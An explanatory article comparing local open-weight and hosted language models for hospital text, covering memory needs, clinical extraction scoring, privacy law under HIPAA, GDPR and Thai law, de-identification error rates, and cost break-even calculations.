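# Open-weight and proprietary language models for clinical text: privacy, cost, and failures to follow instructions and call tools

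## What local and hosted language models are

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing which fragments are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating until the answer is complete. Hospitals and medical researchers use these models on the free text in patient records to extract diagnoses from clinic letters, summarise hospital stays, and remove names from notes before sharing them for research.

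A *hosted model* runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A hospital pays to use it and sends requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface, a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another). A hospital can instead download an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on its own machines as a *local model*. Local models keep patient data inside the hospital and can cost less. But hospital hardware usually limits them to smaller sizes, and small models more often ignore instructions about the format of an answer or fail to use software tools correctly. These failures may come from the model, the software around it, or a hardware budget that ruled out a better model, and a hospital that misidentifies the cause may buy a server to fix a problem that changing a setting would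 have solved.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a cancer registry wants the tumour stage from several thousand pathology reports. For each report, a short program builds a message from the instruction "extract tumour stage from this pathology report as JSON" and the text of the report. JSON is a plain-text format of named fields, for example `{"stage": "pT2"}`, where pT2 is a pathologist's code for the extent of the tumour. A database can load this without anyone retyping it. A careful developer also writes a *schema*, which formally specifies the answer's fields, types and permitted values. An answer that breaks the required format is an *invalid output*, even if a person could find the right stage in it.

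To use a hosted model, the program adds the model's name, a limit on the length of the answer and a secret key that identifies the paying customer. It then encrypts the message and sends it to the company's server, which checks the key, runs the model and returns the answer with a count of the text processed. That count determines the bill. The hospital's program reads the JSON and files the stage. Sending the whole report to a machine that the hospital does not control brings in the legal duties attached to protected health information (PHI), the US legal term for health data that can be tied to an identifiable person.

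Calling a local model takes almost the same code as calling a hosted one. vLLM and Ollama are *serving software*, programs that load a model, feed it text and return its output. The sample program on vLLM's *Kimi K3* page uses OpenAI's request format, but it sends requests to "localhost", meaning the same computer, and has the word "EMPTY" in place of the secret key. A hospital would typically run this software on a server in its internal network.

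When a request arrives, the serving software puts the message into a *chat template*, which uses markers to separate the instruction from where the answer should begin. It splits the result into tokens, the units the model processes, then runs the model once for each new token of the answer and converts the output back into text. A company's servers follow much the same steps, but the customer doesn't see them. When a hospital runs a model locally, its own staff choose the model file, template and length limits. A mistake in any of these can spoil the answer even if the model's parameters are exactly as the developer published them.

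### Tokens, parameters and the context window

Language models process text as *tokens*, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Meta measured an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). At that rate, a pathology report of 4,000 characters is about 1,000 tokens. Rare technical terms and languages other than English tend to split into more tokens.

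At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. The software can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same report may yield different answers on different runs. Neither method guarantees valid JSON, because the software picks a closing brace the same way it picks any other token.

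The *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers used to turn the tokens so far into those probabilities. Training sets their values. The first and longest stage uses a huge body of general text and produces a model that continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions. *Instruction tuning* is further training on example requests paired with good responses, and it makes the model respond to "extract tumour stage" by extracting the stage. *Fine-tuning* is the broader term for further training on examples of a particular task.

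The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the instruction, the report and the answer. For *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), a test on Lausanne University Hospital's own French records, a team at the hospital chose models by context window and instruction tuning. The team required a window of at least 8,000 tokens, enough for documents of the hospital's usual length, and so rejected two biomedical models, BioGPT and BioMistral-7B. It rejected a third, BioMedGPT-LM-7B, because that model was not instruction-tuned. Window length has since become less of an obstacle. Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, and Sebastian Raschka's online catalogue of model designs, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists several 2026 models of around 30 billion parameters with windows of 262,144.

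### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a practical speed only when its parameters fit in fast memory, which usually means the memory of a graphics card (GPU). A rough estimate has two terms:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + tokens in context × bytes per token

Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. *Quantisation* stores them with fewer bits, which reduces the memory they need but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a parameter takes half a byte. According to Qwen's guide to *llama.cpp*, a program that runs models on modest hardware, the file holds low-precision parameters and the program converts them back when it computes with them.

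The second term exists because the model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, so as not to recompute them for each new one. Each layer of the network keeps two sets of numbers per token, a key and a value. In the Llama 3 design there are 8 key-value heads per layer, and the model has 32 layers in the 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in the 70-billion one. A head holds 128 numbers, a figure that *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives for the larger version and that the smaller version's dimensions also yield. At 2 bytes per number, one token of context therefore takes:

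- 8 billion parameters: 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes
- 70 billion parameters: 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The table applies the estimate to a single request, with the context kept at 16 bits throughout.

| Model size | Bits per parameter | Parameters | Context of 8,000 tokens | Total | Total with 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | 1.0 GB | 17.0 GB | 32.8 GB |
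| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | 1.0 GB | 5.0 GB | 20.8 GB |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 2.6 GB | 142.6 GB | 181.9 GB |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 2.6 GB | 37.6 GB | 76.9 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger than this. A popular "4-bit" format averages about 4.89 bits per parameter because it keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. The llama.cpp documentation on Mintlify lists the resulting files at 4.9 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model and 43.1 GB for the 70-billion one. The serving software also needs some working memory, and each simultaneous request needs memory for its own context. Processing ten 8,000-token reports at once would take about 10 GB on the smaller model, twice as much as its parameters.

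A workstation graphics card with 24 GB holds the 8-billion-parameter model comfortably, even at 16 bits. The 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs two such cards, with almost no memory to spare, or one data-centre card with 80 GB. A 32-billion-parameter model in the 4.89-bit format takes just under 20 GB, which leaves about 4 GB for context on a 24 GB card. Here, a *small model* is one that fits on a single workstation card, so 32 billion parameters is roughly the upper limit. How much context fits in the remaining memory depends on the model's design. Among the models that Raschka catalogues, IBM's Granite 4.1 with 30 billion parameters uses 256 KiB per token of context. Qwen3.6 with 27 billion uses 64 KiB, because only a quarter of its layers store keys and values that grow with the text.

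A model can need more memory on older graphics cards. The Lausanne hospital team had three older cards with 24 GB each, 72 GB in all, and tested models of 8 to 24 billion parameters without quantisation. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest would have needed 48 GB. But the cards did not support the particular 16-bit format in which some of the models came, so the software expanded those models' parameters to 32 bits, which doubles the memory required. A 24-billion-parameter model then takes 96 GB. Layers that did not fit on the cards had to go in the server's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

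### Open weights, open source and what a hospital can run

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. To meet that definition, a developer must release the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required description of its data. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) gives Pythia and OLMo as examples of fully open models, and lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi among those with only open weights. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*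 (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) prefers the term "open-weight" because of this distinction.

Secret training data matter little to a hospital that only wants to run a model, but they prevent researchers outside the company from checking whether the questions of a published test were in the training text. The licence matters to both. Many open-weight models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, but the licence for a 3.35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, small enough to run on a laptop, excludes commercial use.

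Open-weight models don't have to be run locally. Companies also sell access to them on their own servers, and these services are heavily used. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosted models. A hospital that sends reports to a hosted open-weight model is sending patient text to an outside company, just as it would with a proprietary model.

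The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open model's score on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The measure excludes unreleased models, so the lag behind companies' best internal models may be longer.

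Other measurements give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because public questions end up in training data. Hospital notes are also mostly unpublished, so the longer figure may be the safer guide for them, although no general index measures how well a model reads a pathology report.

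Few hospitals could run the models behind those headline figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters, about 104 billion, for any one token. This saves computation but very little memory, since the next token may need different parameters and all of them must be kept available. At 4 bits per parameter, the parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot developed the model from Kimi K3, which is the same size and for which vLLM specifies at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre processors.

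Published hardware guides can understate how much memory a model needs. Nahm and colleagues place DeepSeek V3.2 in a class that needs 20 to 30 GB at 4 bits, which is enough for only the parameters active for each token. The full model has more than 600 billion parameters and needs over 300 GB. Their figure of about 5 GB for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model agrees with the estimate above.

For a hospital, the relevant gap is between the best hosted model and the best model its own machines can run. Mozilla sorted open models by the hardware they need. The best one that runs on a single server scored ten index points below the overall leader, and the best one that runs on a single graphics card scored twenty-three points below. Clinical studies of local deployment often use models of roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are at the lower end of this hardware range. Their results show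 what models on such hardware can do, but little about open-weight models in general.

### Clinical text tasks and how researchers score them

*Extraction* turns free text into named values, as in the tumour-stage request. The Lausanne team had models search 400 oncology discharge letters for side effects of immune therapy, such as colitis or hepatitis. *Classification* assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "new fracture" or "no new fracture" for a scan report. *De-identification* finds names, dates, addresses and other identifying details so that a program can remove them. *Summarising* condenses a long document. The Lausanne team also had models shorten discharge letters to about 300 words. *Question answering* ranges from exam questions to queries about a particular record.

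In *agent* work, the model operates in a loop. It issues a *tool call*, a structured message naming a function to run, such as a search for a patient's latest potassium result. The program around the model, called the *harness*, runs the function, returns the result and determines when the task is finished. In records systems, these functions often use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for exchanging health data.

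*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 public benchmarks that cover much of this range, from exam questions and medical arithmetic to simulated consultations, and reports results for 61 models. The open-weight models ran on vLLM with up to eight data-centre GPUs, far more than a workstation has.

Extraction studies mostly report an F1 score. Suppose a pathologist's reference for one breast cancer report contains five items: pT2, pN1 (a code for spread to nearby lymph nodes), grade 2, oestrogen receptor positive, HER2 negative. The model returns four: pT2, pN1, grade 3, oestrogen receptor positive. Three of its four items are right, so its *precision* is 3/4, or 0.75. It found three of the five true items, so its *recall* is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

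F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by listing everything or by returning only the item it is most confident about. When a task has several categories, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the plain average. This average, called macro-F1, gives a rare side effect as much weight as a common one.

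*Exact match* is stricter, scoring an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The record above scores 0 as a whole, though its stage field alone scores 1. If the model had written "T2" or "stage pT2", a literal comparison would also score that field 0, although an oncologist would accept either.

Warner and colleagues' first program for grading multiple-choice questions marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. Small models and medically fine-tuned ones departed from the requested format more often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The researchers then wrote a more tolerant grader that accepts the letter of the right option, its text, or both. This is a fair way to measure medical knowledge, but a model that scores well under it may still produce records that a registry's database rejects because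 of their format.

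## Where patient text goes and who can see it

When a cancer registry sends a pathology report to a hosted model, the provider's computers hold the text in readable form for at least the seconds the model takes to run. What happens to the text afterwards depends mostly on the contract. With a local model, who can read the text depends on the hospital's staff, logs and network settings. US, EU and Thai law allow both arrangements under certain conditions, although researchers often write as if the law ruled out hosted models.

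### On a company's servers

Encryption protects patient text only until it reaches the provider's server, which has to decrypt it to run the model. The provider may then log requests and answers so that engineers can trace faults. Automatic filters look for signs of misuse, and employees may read the text those filters flag. The provider may also keep text to train later models, or pass it to subcontractors such as the cloud firm whose machines it rents.

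In 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms allowed it to keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. It did not train on them unless the customer opted in. Customers with special approval could have "zero data retention", which meant OpenAI did not store the text after returning the answer. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also kept text for up to 30 days to check for abuse and let approved customers opt out. Both companies let some customers choose the region.

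Personal chat accounts had looser terms, and OpenAI could train on those conversations unless the user turned this off. A doctor who pastes a discharge letter into a personal account bypasses any terms the hospital has negotiated. Providers often revise their terms, so a hospital needs to check which terms apply when it signs and whether the contract lets the provider change them later.

A court can order a company to keep text it had promised to delete. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. According to OpenAI, the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with such an agreement. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26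 September 2025, although OpenAI kept some of the text it had already saved.

A hospital relying on the standard 30-day deletion could have had patient text in storage for months because of an unrelated lawsuit. With zero retention, the provider had no log to preserve. Courts can also demand records from a hospital directly, but then the hospital knows about the demand and can contest it.

### On the hospital's own server

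Running the model locally avoids sending patient text to an outside company, but copies of the text still remain. The registry's program sends each report over the hospital network to the serving software, which may write it to a log. The program may also keep its own record of requests to help developers investigate wrong answers, and backups then copy both. System administrators can usually read all of this. A log of prompts can become a second set of medical records that lacks the main records system's controls on who can open each patient's file.

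Nahm and colleagues favour local hosting for dermatology but acknowledge that it moves the risk from sending data outside to governing it inside. They note that staff may keep what users type to fine-tune a model later, or that weak access controls may expose it. They recommend access controls, audit trails and an explicit policy on logging prompts.

A wrong network setting can open the server to outsiders. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and requires no password. To share the model with other departments, an administrator changes a setting so that Ollama accepts requests from other machines. If the firewall also lets in traffic from the internet, anyone who finds the address can use the model. Cisco's security researchers found more than 1,100 Ollama servers exposed this way in 2025.

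An exposed model server does not automatically disclose patient notes. The model's parameters don't change when it processes a report, so a stranger can't retrieve the previous report simply by sending a new request. The danger is greater if the same machine stores readable logs, or if the program around the model will search patient records for anyone who asks.

Fine-tuning is different because it changes the parameters. Training raises the probability of the text in the examples, and a model can learn some passages well enough to reproduce them when given the opening words. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating many samples and searching them for likely copies. Some passages contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

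The evidence on clinical notes is more reassuring, though limited. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT on hospital notes and tried to recover which patients had which conditions. Simple methods largely failed. But BERT fills in missing words and does not write long passages, so this result is little evidence of whether a generative model would repeat a note. Until a hospital has tested its own fine-tuned model for memorised text, it should protect the model file as carefully as the notes used to train it. This applies even to models trained to remove names, since their training notes must contain names.

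### The law permits hosted models, on conditions

Studies of local models often overstate the legal case for them. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) write in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* that sending health information outside the hospital contravenes many data protection laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) state in the abstract of *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* that extraction from dental notes "must run locally". Later in the paper, they write that outside processing depends on institutional review, contracts and regulatory compliance, which is much closer to what the law requires.

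According to HHS, the US health department, a hospital may use a cloud service to store or process electronic PHI if it signs a *business associate agreement* (BAA) with the provider and otherwise follows the HIPAA rules. The agreement sets out what the provider may do with the data and requires it to keep the data secure. The provider is also directly liable under HIPAA if it uses or discloses PHI without authority, fails to safeguard it, or fails to tell the hospital about a breach. Nahm and colleagues note that OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services offer such agreements on their enterprise tiers.

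The BAA also determines whether the company may train on the text. Under the regulation, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a business associate may use or disclose PHI only as its contract permits or requires, "or as required by law". The company therefore can't train on PHI unless the contract allows it, and the contract can't authorise most uses that would be illegal for the hospital itself. The exception for uses required by law can cover court orders like the one against OpenAI.

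A hospital that runs an open-weight model on a rented graphics card in a company's data centre also needs a BAA. The law firm ZwillGen (2016) reported that HHS counts a cloud company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted PHI and has no key. The case for a BAA is stronger when the rented server runs a model, because the server has to hold readable text.

Even with a signed agreement, HHS requires both parties to analyse the risks to the PHI they handle. The US regulation *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, published in the eCFR, adds a "minimum necessary" rule. Where the rule applies, a hospital must limit what it discloses to the amount reasonably necessary for the purpose, and it may not send an entire medical record without a specific justification. For a tumour stage, this suggests sending only the pathology report.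 The rule also requires the hospital to identify the staff who need PHI for their work and make reasonable efforts to restrict access to them, so a prompt log that every administrator can open is hard to justify.

### Health data and foreign transfers under EU law

Article 9 of the GDPR (text on EUR-Lex) bans the processing of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include the patient's explicit consent, medical diagnosis and care under a duty of professional secrecy, public health, and scientific research with legal safeguards. Individual countries may add further conditions.

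The ban covers processing on any machine, so a hospital needs an exception whether the model is local or hosted. Dorémus and colleagues ran their models only on a secure server at their own institution in Bordeaux, but still obtained authorisation from the French data protection authority and approval from an ethics committee.

When an outside company processes patient data for a hospital, Article 28 of the GDPR adds requirements similar to those of a business associate agreement (BAA) under HIPAA. The hospital must choose a company that provides sufficient guarantees of protection and sign a binding contract with it. The company may process the data only on the hospital's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise, and it needs written authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor. The company would therefore need an instruction from the hospital to train a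 general model on patient text, and the hospital would need a legal basis for giving one.

Sending the text outside the EU requires one more legal step. The simplest is an *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission finds that the destination protects personal data adequately. Without one, the hospital and the company can use standard contract clauses that the Commission has adopted, as long as patients keep enforceable rights. There are a few exceptions for particular situations, such as when a patient who knows the risks explicitly consents.

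The adequacy decision for the United States rests on the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, whose future is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the EU's top court struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020 because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards. The first court challenge to the current framework failed in September 2025, and the challenger, French politician Philippe Latombe, appealed that October.

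A US Supreme Court ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, then raised doubts about the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of the framework. The privacy campaign group noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling had major implications for these transfers. Duball (2026) reported on 19 November, in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, that officials responsible for the framework on both sides disagreed. The officials have an interest in defending their own agreement, and noyb's founder brought the cases that ended the two earlier ones, so neither view settles what the EU court will do. A hospital that relies on the framework should have another legal basis ready.

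Foreign court orders can put a provider in conflict with EU law. Under Article 48 of GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, though other grounds for a transfer may still apply. A US company that holds a European hospital's text could therefore receive an order that US law requires it to obey but EU law doesn't recognise. Processing the text in a European region avoids routinely transferring it to the US, but the company remains subject to US courts. If the company stores no text, it has much less to hand over when a court orders it to disclose old requests.

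### Thailand's rules on health data

*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Thai Clinical Information Extraction* (Kosolsombat, Chatsiraphon and colleagues, 2026) states that Thailand's data protection act "explicitly restricts" the transfer of health data to third-party cloud services. The act's sections on health data, disclosure and foreign transfers do not mention cloud services, but they set conditions similar to GDPR's.

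The Government Gazette's *Personal Data Protection Act 2019* (2019, unofficial translation) prohibits collecting health data without explicit consent, with exceptions that include diagnosis, treatment and research (section 26). Section 27 allows a hospital to disclose data collected under those exceptions without asking for consent, as long as it keeps a record. Section 28 requires a foreign destination to have adequate data protection unless, for example, the patient consents knowing that the destination's standards fall short. Section 29 also allows transfers with other suitable safeguards, including transfers within a group of companies that has a certified policy.

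Thailand's regulator issued detailed rules under sections 28 and 29 in December 2023. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Unveils Regulations for Cross-Border Personal Data Transfer* (2024), they were due to take effect on 24 March 2024. Thai law does not impose a general ban on hosted models, though a clinic may still have good reasons to keep its records on its own server.

Individual hospitals can be stricter than the law. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* describes work done under restrictions that ruled out outside services for patient data. Researchers have to follow such a policy even if the law would permit those services, but a hospital can change its own policy.

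### Removing identifiers before sending

A hospital can reduce what a model provider learns by removing identifying details from text before sending it to the hosted model. A program on the hospital's own machines finds each identifier and replaces it with a placeholder, such as "[NAME-1]" for a patient's surname. If the answer needs the real name, the program restores it from a table that stays at the hospital. Removing the identifiers often requires a local model, so the hospital may still have to run one. Some hybrid systems go further by having a local model read the records while the hosted model plans the work.

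HIPAA offers two ways to show that a text no longer identifies anyone:

- The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and all parts of dates except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.
- A qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, taking into account other information that the recipient could reasonably obtain, and documents the analysis.

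The first method is simpler but removes much that a doctor would want. It removes exact ages over 89 and any location smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode where enough people live. It also removes days and months from dates, so a model can't determine whether a rash appeared two days or two months after a new drug. The Lausanne team kept the order of events in its research data by shifting all the dates in a document by the same random amount, between one and three years. US law also has an intermediate category, the *limited data set*, which keeps dates and towns but excludes names and other direct identifiers. A limited data set is still PHI, but a hospital may share one for research, public health or its own operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement.

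No automatic method finds every identifier. Dorémus and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 6,097 notes from the emergency department in Bordeaux, after prompting alone had failed to give useful results. They tested the models on 3,000 other notes, of which 935 contained at least one identifier. The best model, Mistral 7B, removed every identifier from 93.3% of those 935 notes, leaving about 63 with at least one. When the researchers counted only names, the figure rose to 99.2%. Four notes still contained a name, which belonged to a patient in one note and to medical staff in the other three.

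Those notes were short, averaging about 440 characters, and the ones with identifiers contained about two each. A discharge letter gives a model many more chances to miss something. Suppose a hospital prepares 10,000 notes with 20 identifiers each. A model with 99% recall would leave 2,000 of the 200,000 identifiers in place.

If the program is equally likely to miss any identifier, and misses are independent, the chance that it removes every identifier from a note is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. The other 18% of notes, about 1,820, still contain at least one identifier. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

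| Recall per identifier | Identifiers left | Notes with at least one left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10,000 | about 6,420 |
| 98% | 4,000 | about 3,320 |
| 99% | 2,000 | about 1,820 |
| 99.9% | 200 | about 200 |

In practice, misses tend to cluster, because a program that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears in a letter. Fewer notes would then be affected, but those notes would be easier to trace to a patient. Nahm and colleagues cite a study in which two Llama 3 models found more than 98% of identifiers in medical documents. That is a good result for a research tool, but at exactly 98%, a third of the notes in this example would still contain an identifier. Small models without task-specific training do much worse, as the Lausanne team found on its own records.

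The harm from a missed identifier depends on what remains in the note and who receives it. A patient's full name beside an HIV result can do far more harm than a nurse's first name. Under US law, the method based on the list of 18 identifiers does not allow for a small error rate, so a note that still contains a patient's name has not met it. If the hospital sends that note to a company without a BAA, it may have disclosed PHI unlawfully. The expert method can accommodate a measured miss rate if the expert judges the remaining risk to be very small.

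If a hospital has a business associate agreement, any identifier missed during removal reaches a company that has agreed to protect health information and is liable if it doesn't. Removing identifiers therefore works better as an additional safeguard than as a replacement for the contract. Even perfect removal may not make a note anonymous, because a rare disease or a very specific history can identify a patient without any name, as Dorémus and colleagues point out. They describe their output as pseudonymised. Under GDPR, pseudonymisation is a way to protect personal data, so a European hospital should not assume that the regulation stops applying to pseudonymised notes.

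### Whether a small hospital should keep the text itself

Dermatology is one of the stronger cases for local hosting. Nahm and colleagues point out that its records include photographs of patients' bodies, which may show identifiable features, and conditions that carry stigma, such as sexually transmitted infections. A distinctive tattoo can identify a patient even after names are removed. For stigmatized conditions, they strongly prefer a local model and advise against a hosted one unless there is a clear justification. They also want clinics to depend less on a provider's data policies, which can change after a clinic has built its work around them.

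They cite a British teledermatology platform that disclosed patients' photographs without proper authorisation in 2021. The case shows that an outside company can mishandle sensitive images, but not that a clinic would have protected them better.

A small hospital may secure a server less well than a large provider does. Someone has to install security updates, restrict access to the logs, test the backups and notice an intruder, and a clinic with no IT staff may have nobody to do it. Nahm and colleagues write that a hosted service under a BAA may be the better choice for a practice that has no on-site support, ageing hardware or frequent power cuts. They also suggest a mixed arrangement, in which routine notes stay on the local server and difficult diagnostic questions go to a HIPAA-compliant service with explicit consent.

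A large provider has more security staff, but it also holds data from many customers, which makes it a more attractive target. A hospital that uses a hosted model still has to protect its own records system, since the notes start there. A local model therefore adds the least security work at a hospital that already maintains well-protected servers for its records. A clinic whose records already sit with an outside company would have to build that protection just for the model, and it may be safer using a hosted model with a BAA, zero retention and a program that sends only the text each task needs.

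## When running a model locally is cheaper

Companies charge for hosted models by the token, so a hospital that sends no notes in a month pays nothing. A local model costs almost as much in a quiet month as in a busy one, because most of the money goes to a graphics card and the people who maintain it. Running a model locally therefore saves money only above a certain number of notes per month. That number depends mainly on which hosted model the hospital would otherwise use, and for the cheapest hosted models it can exceed what a single card can process.

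### The break-even formula

The cost of processing a note with a hosted model is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. Output tokens, which include any reasoning the model writes before its answer, usually cost several times more than input tokens.

Local costs divide into a fixed part and a running part. The fixed part is the price of the hardware, spread over the years it will be in use, plus staff time. The running part is mostly the electricity the card uses while it works. The two options cost the same when:

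notes per month = monthly fixed local cost / (hosted cost per note − local running cost per note)

Running a model locally is never cheaper if the hosted cost per note is below the local running cost per note. The break-even number of notes also has to be compared with the card's capacity, because a second card adds another fixed cost.

### One card against two hosted models

Take a note of 2,000 input tokens with an answer of 300 tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna, its cheap model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. In November, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list had the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40. Anthropic charges the same for its own top public model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The note therefore costs:

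- GPT-6 Luna: 2,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 300 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.00035
- GPT-6.2 Astra: 2,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 300 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.028

Suppose the hospital buys a $10,000 graphics card to run the model locally. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) gives roughly that price for an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory. Over three years of use, the card costs $278 a month. If an engineer also spends ten hours a month on the system at $80 an hour, the fixed cost is $1,078 a month, excluding the rest of the server and the electricity it uses when idle.

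The running cost per note depends on how fast the model processes notes. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a 12-billion-parameter model could process 4,500 short radiology reports an hour on one card. The notes in this example have almost three times as many tokens in total and seven times as many output tokens, so 1,000 notes an hour is a reasonable guess. A 350-watt card at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour uses 4.2 cents of electricity an hour, or about $0.00004 per note.

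With these figures, the local model breaks even with Astra at about 39,000 notes a month and with Luna at about 3.5 million. The table gives the monthly cost for a small clinic and for a large hospital.

| Notes per month | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra | Local, card and electricity only | Local, with ten staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.70 | $56 | $278 | $1,078 |
| 500,000 | $175 | $14,000 | $299 | $1,099 |

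Buying a card would not save the clinic money. The large hospital saves almost $13,000 a month if the local model can replace Astra, but loses money if Luna would have been good enough. One card can't break even with Luna at this speed. Running day and night for 30 days, it processes 720,000 notes, but it would need to process about 900,000 to cover its own price, even if staff cost nothing.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) uses the same comparison to find when the total spent on each option becomes equal. At 50,000 notes a month, the local model in this example saves about $600 a month compared with Astra, after staff and electricity costs. These savings cover the price of the card in about 17 months.

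Discounts and surcharges change these figures. OpenAI charges 40% less for Astra if the customer can wait up to eight hours for results. This suits a registry working through old reports, and it raises the break-even from 39,000 notes to about 64,000. OpenAI charges 10% more to keep processing in a chosen region, and Anthropic charges 10% more to keep it in the US.

### Staff time, idle time and falling prices

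Staff time can easily cost more than the hardware. Forty hours a month is about a quarter of a full-time job.

| Staff time per month | Monthly fixed cost | Break-even with Luna | Break-even with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $278 | 902,000 notes | 9,900 notes |
| 10 hours | $1,078 | 3.5 million notes | 39,000 notes |
| 40 hours | $3,478 | 11.3 million notes | 124,000 notes |

A hospital whose engineers already maintain similar servers may be close to the top row, while one that has to hire someone is closer to the bottom row or below it.

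Idle time also raises the cost per note. With ten staff hours, a note costs about 0.15 cents if the card is always busy, 1.5 cents if it is busy a tenth of the time, and 15 cents if it is busy a hundredth of the time. Astra costs 2.8 cents per note. Clinics produce most of their notes during the day, so a card that has to process notes immediately will be idle at night unless the hospital gives it other work, such as a backlog of old records.

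Published capacity figures often include an assumption about how much of the time the hardware sits idle. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* lists $30,000 of hardware for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a speed of 220 tokens per second and a capacity of 139.4 million tokens a month. At that speed, generating 139.4 million tokens takes 176 hours, or 22 eight-hour days. Over three years, the hardware costs about $6 per million tokens on that schedule and about $1.50 if it runs continuously.

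Renting a card by the hour avoids most of the idle cost. On 3 November 2026, an H100, a data-centre card, rented for an average of $2.73 an hour on Akash's marketplace. At that price, a month costs $1,966 if the card runs continuously and about $1,310 if the customer switches it off for eight hours a night. But renting sends patient text to an outside company, which requires contracts.

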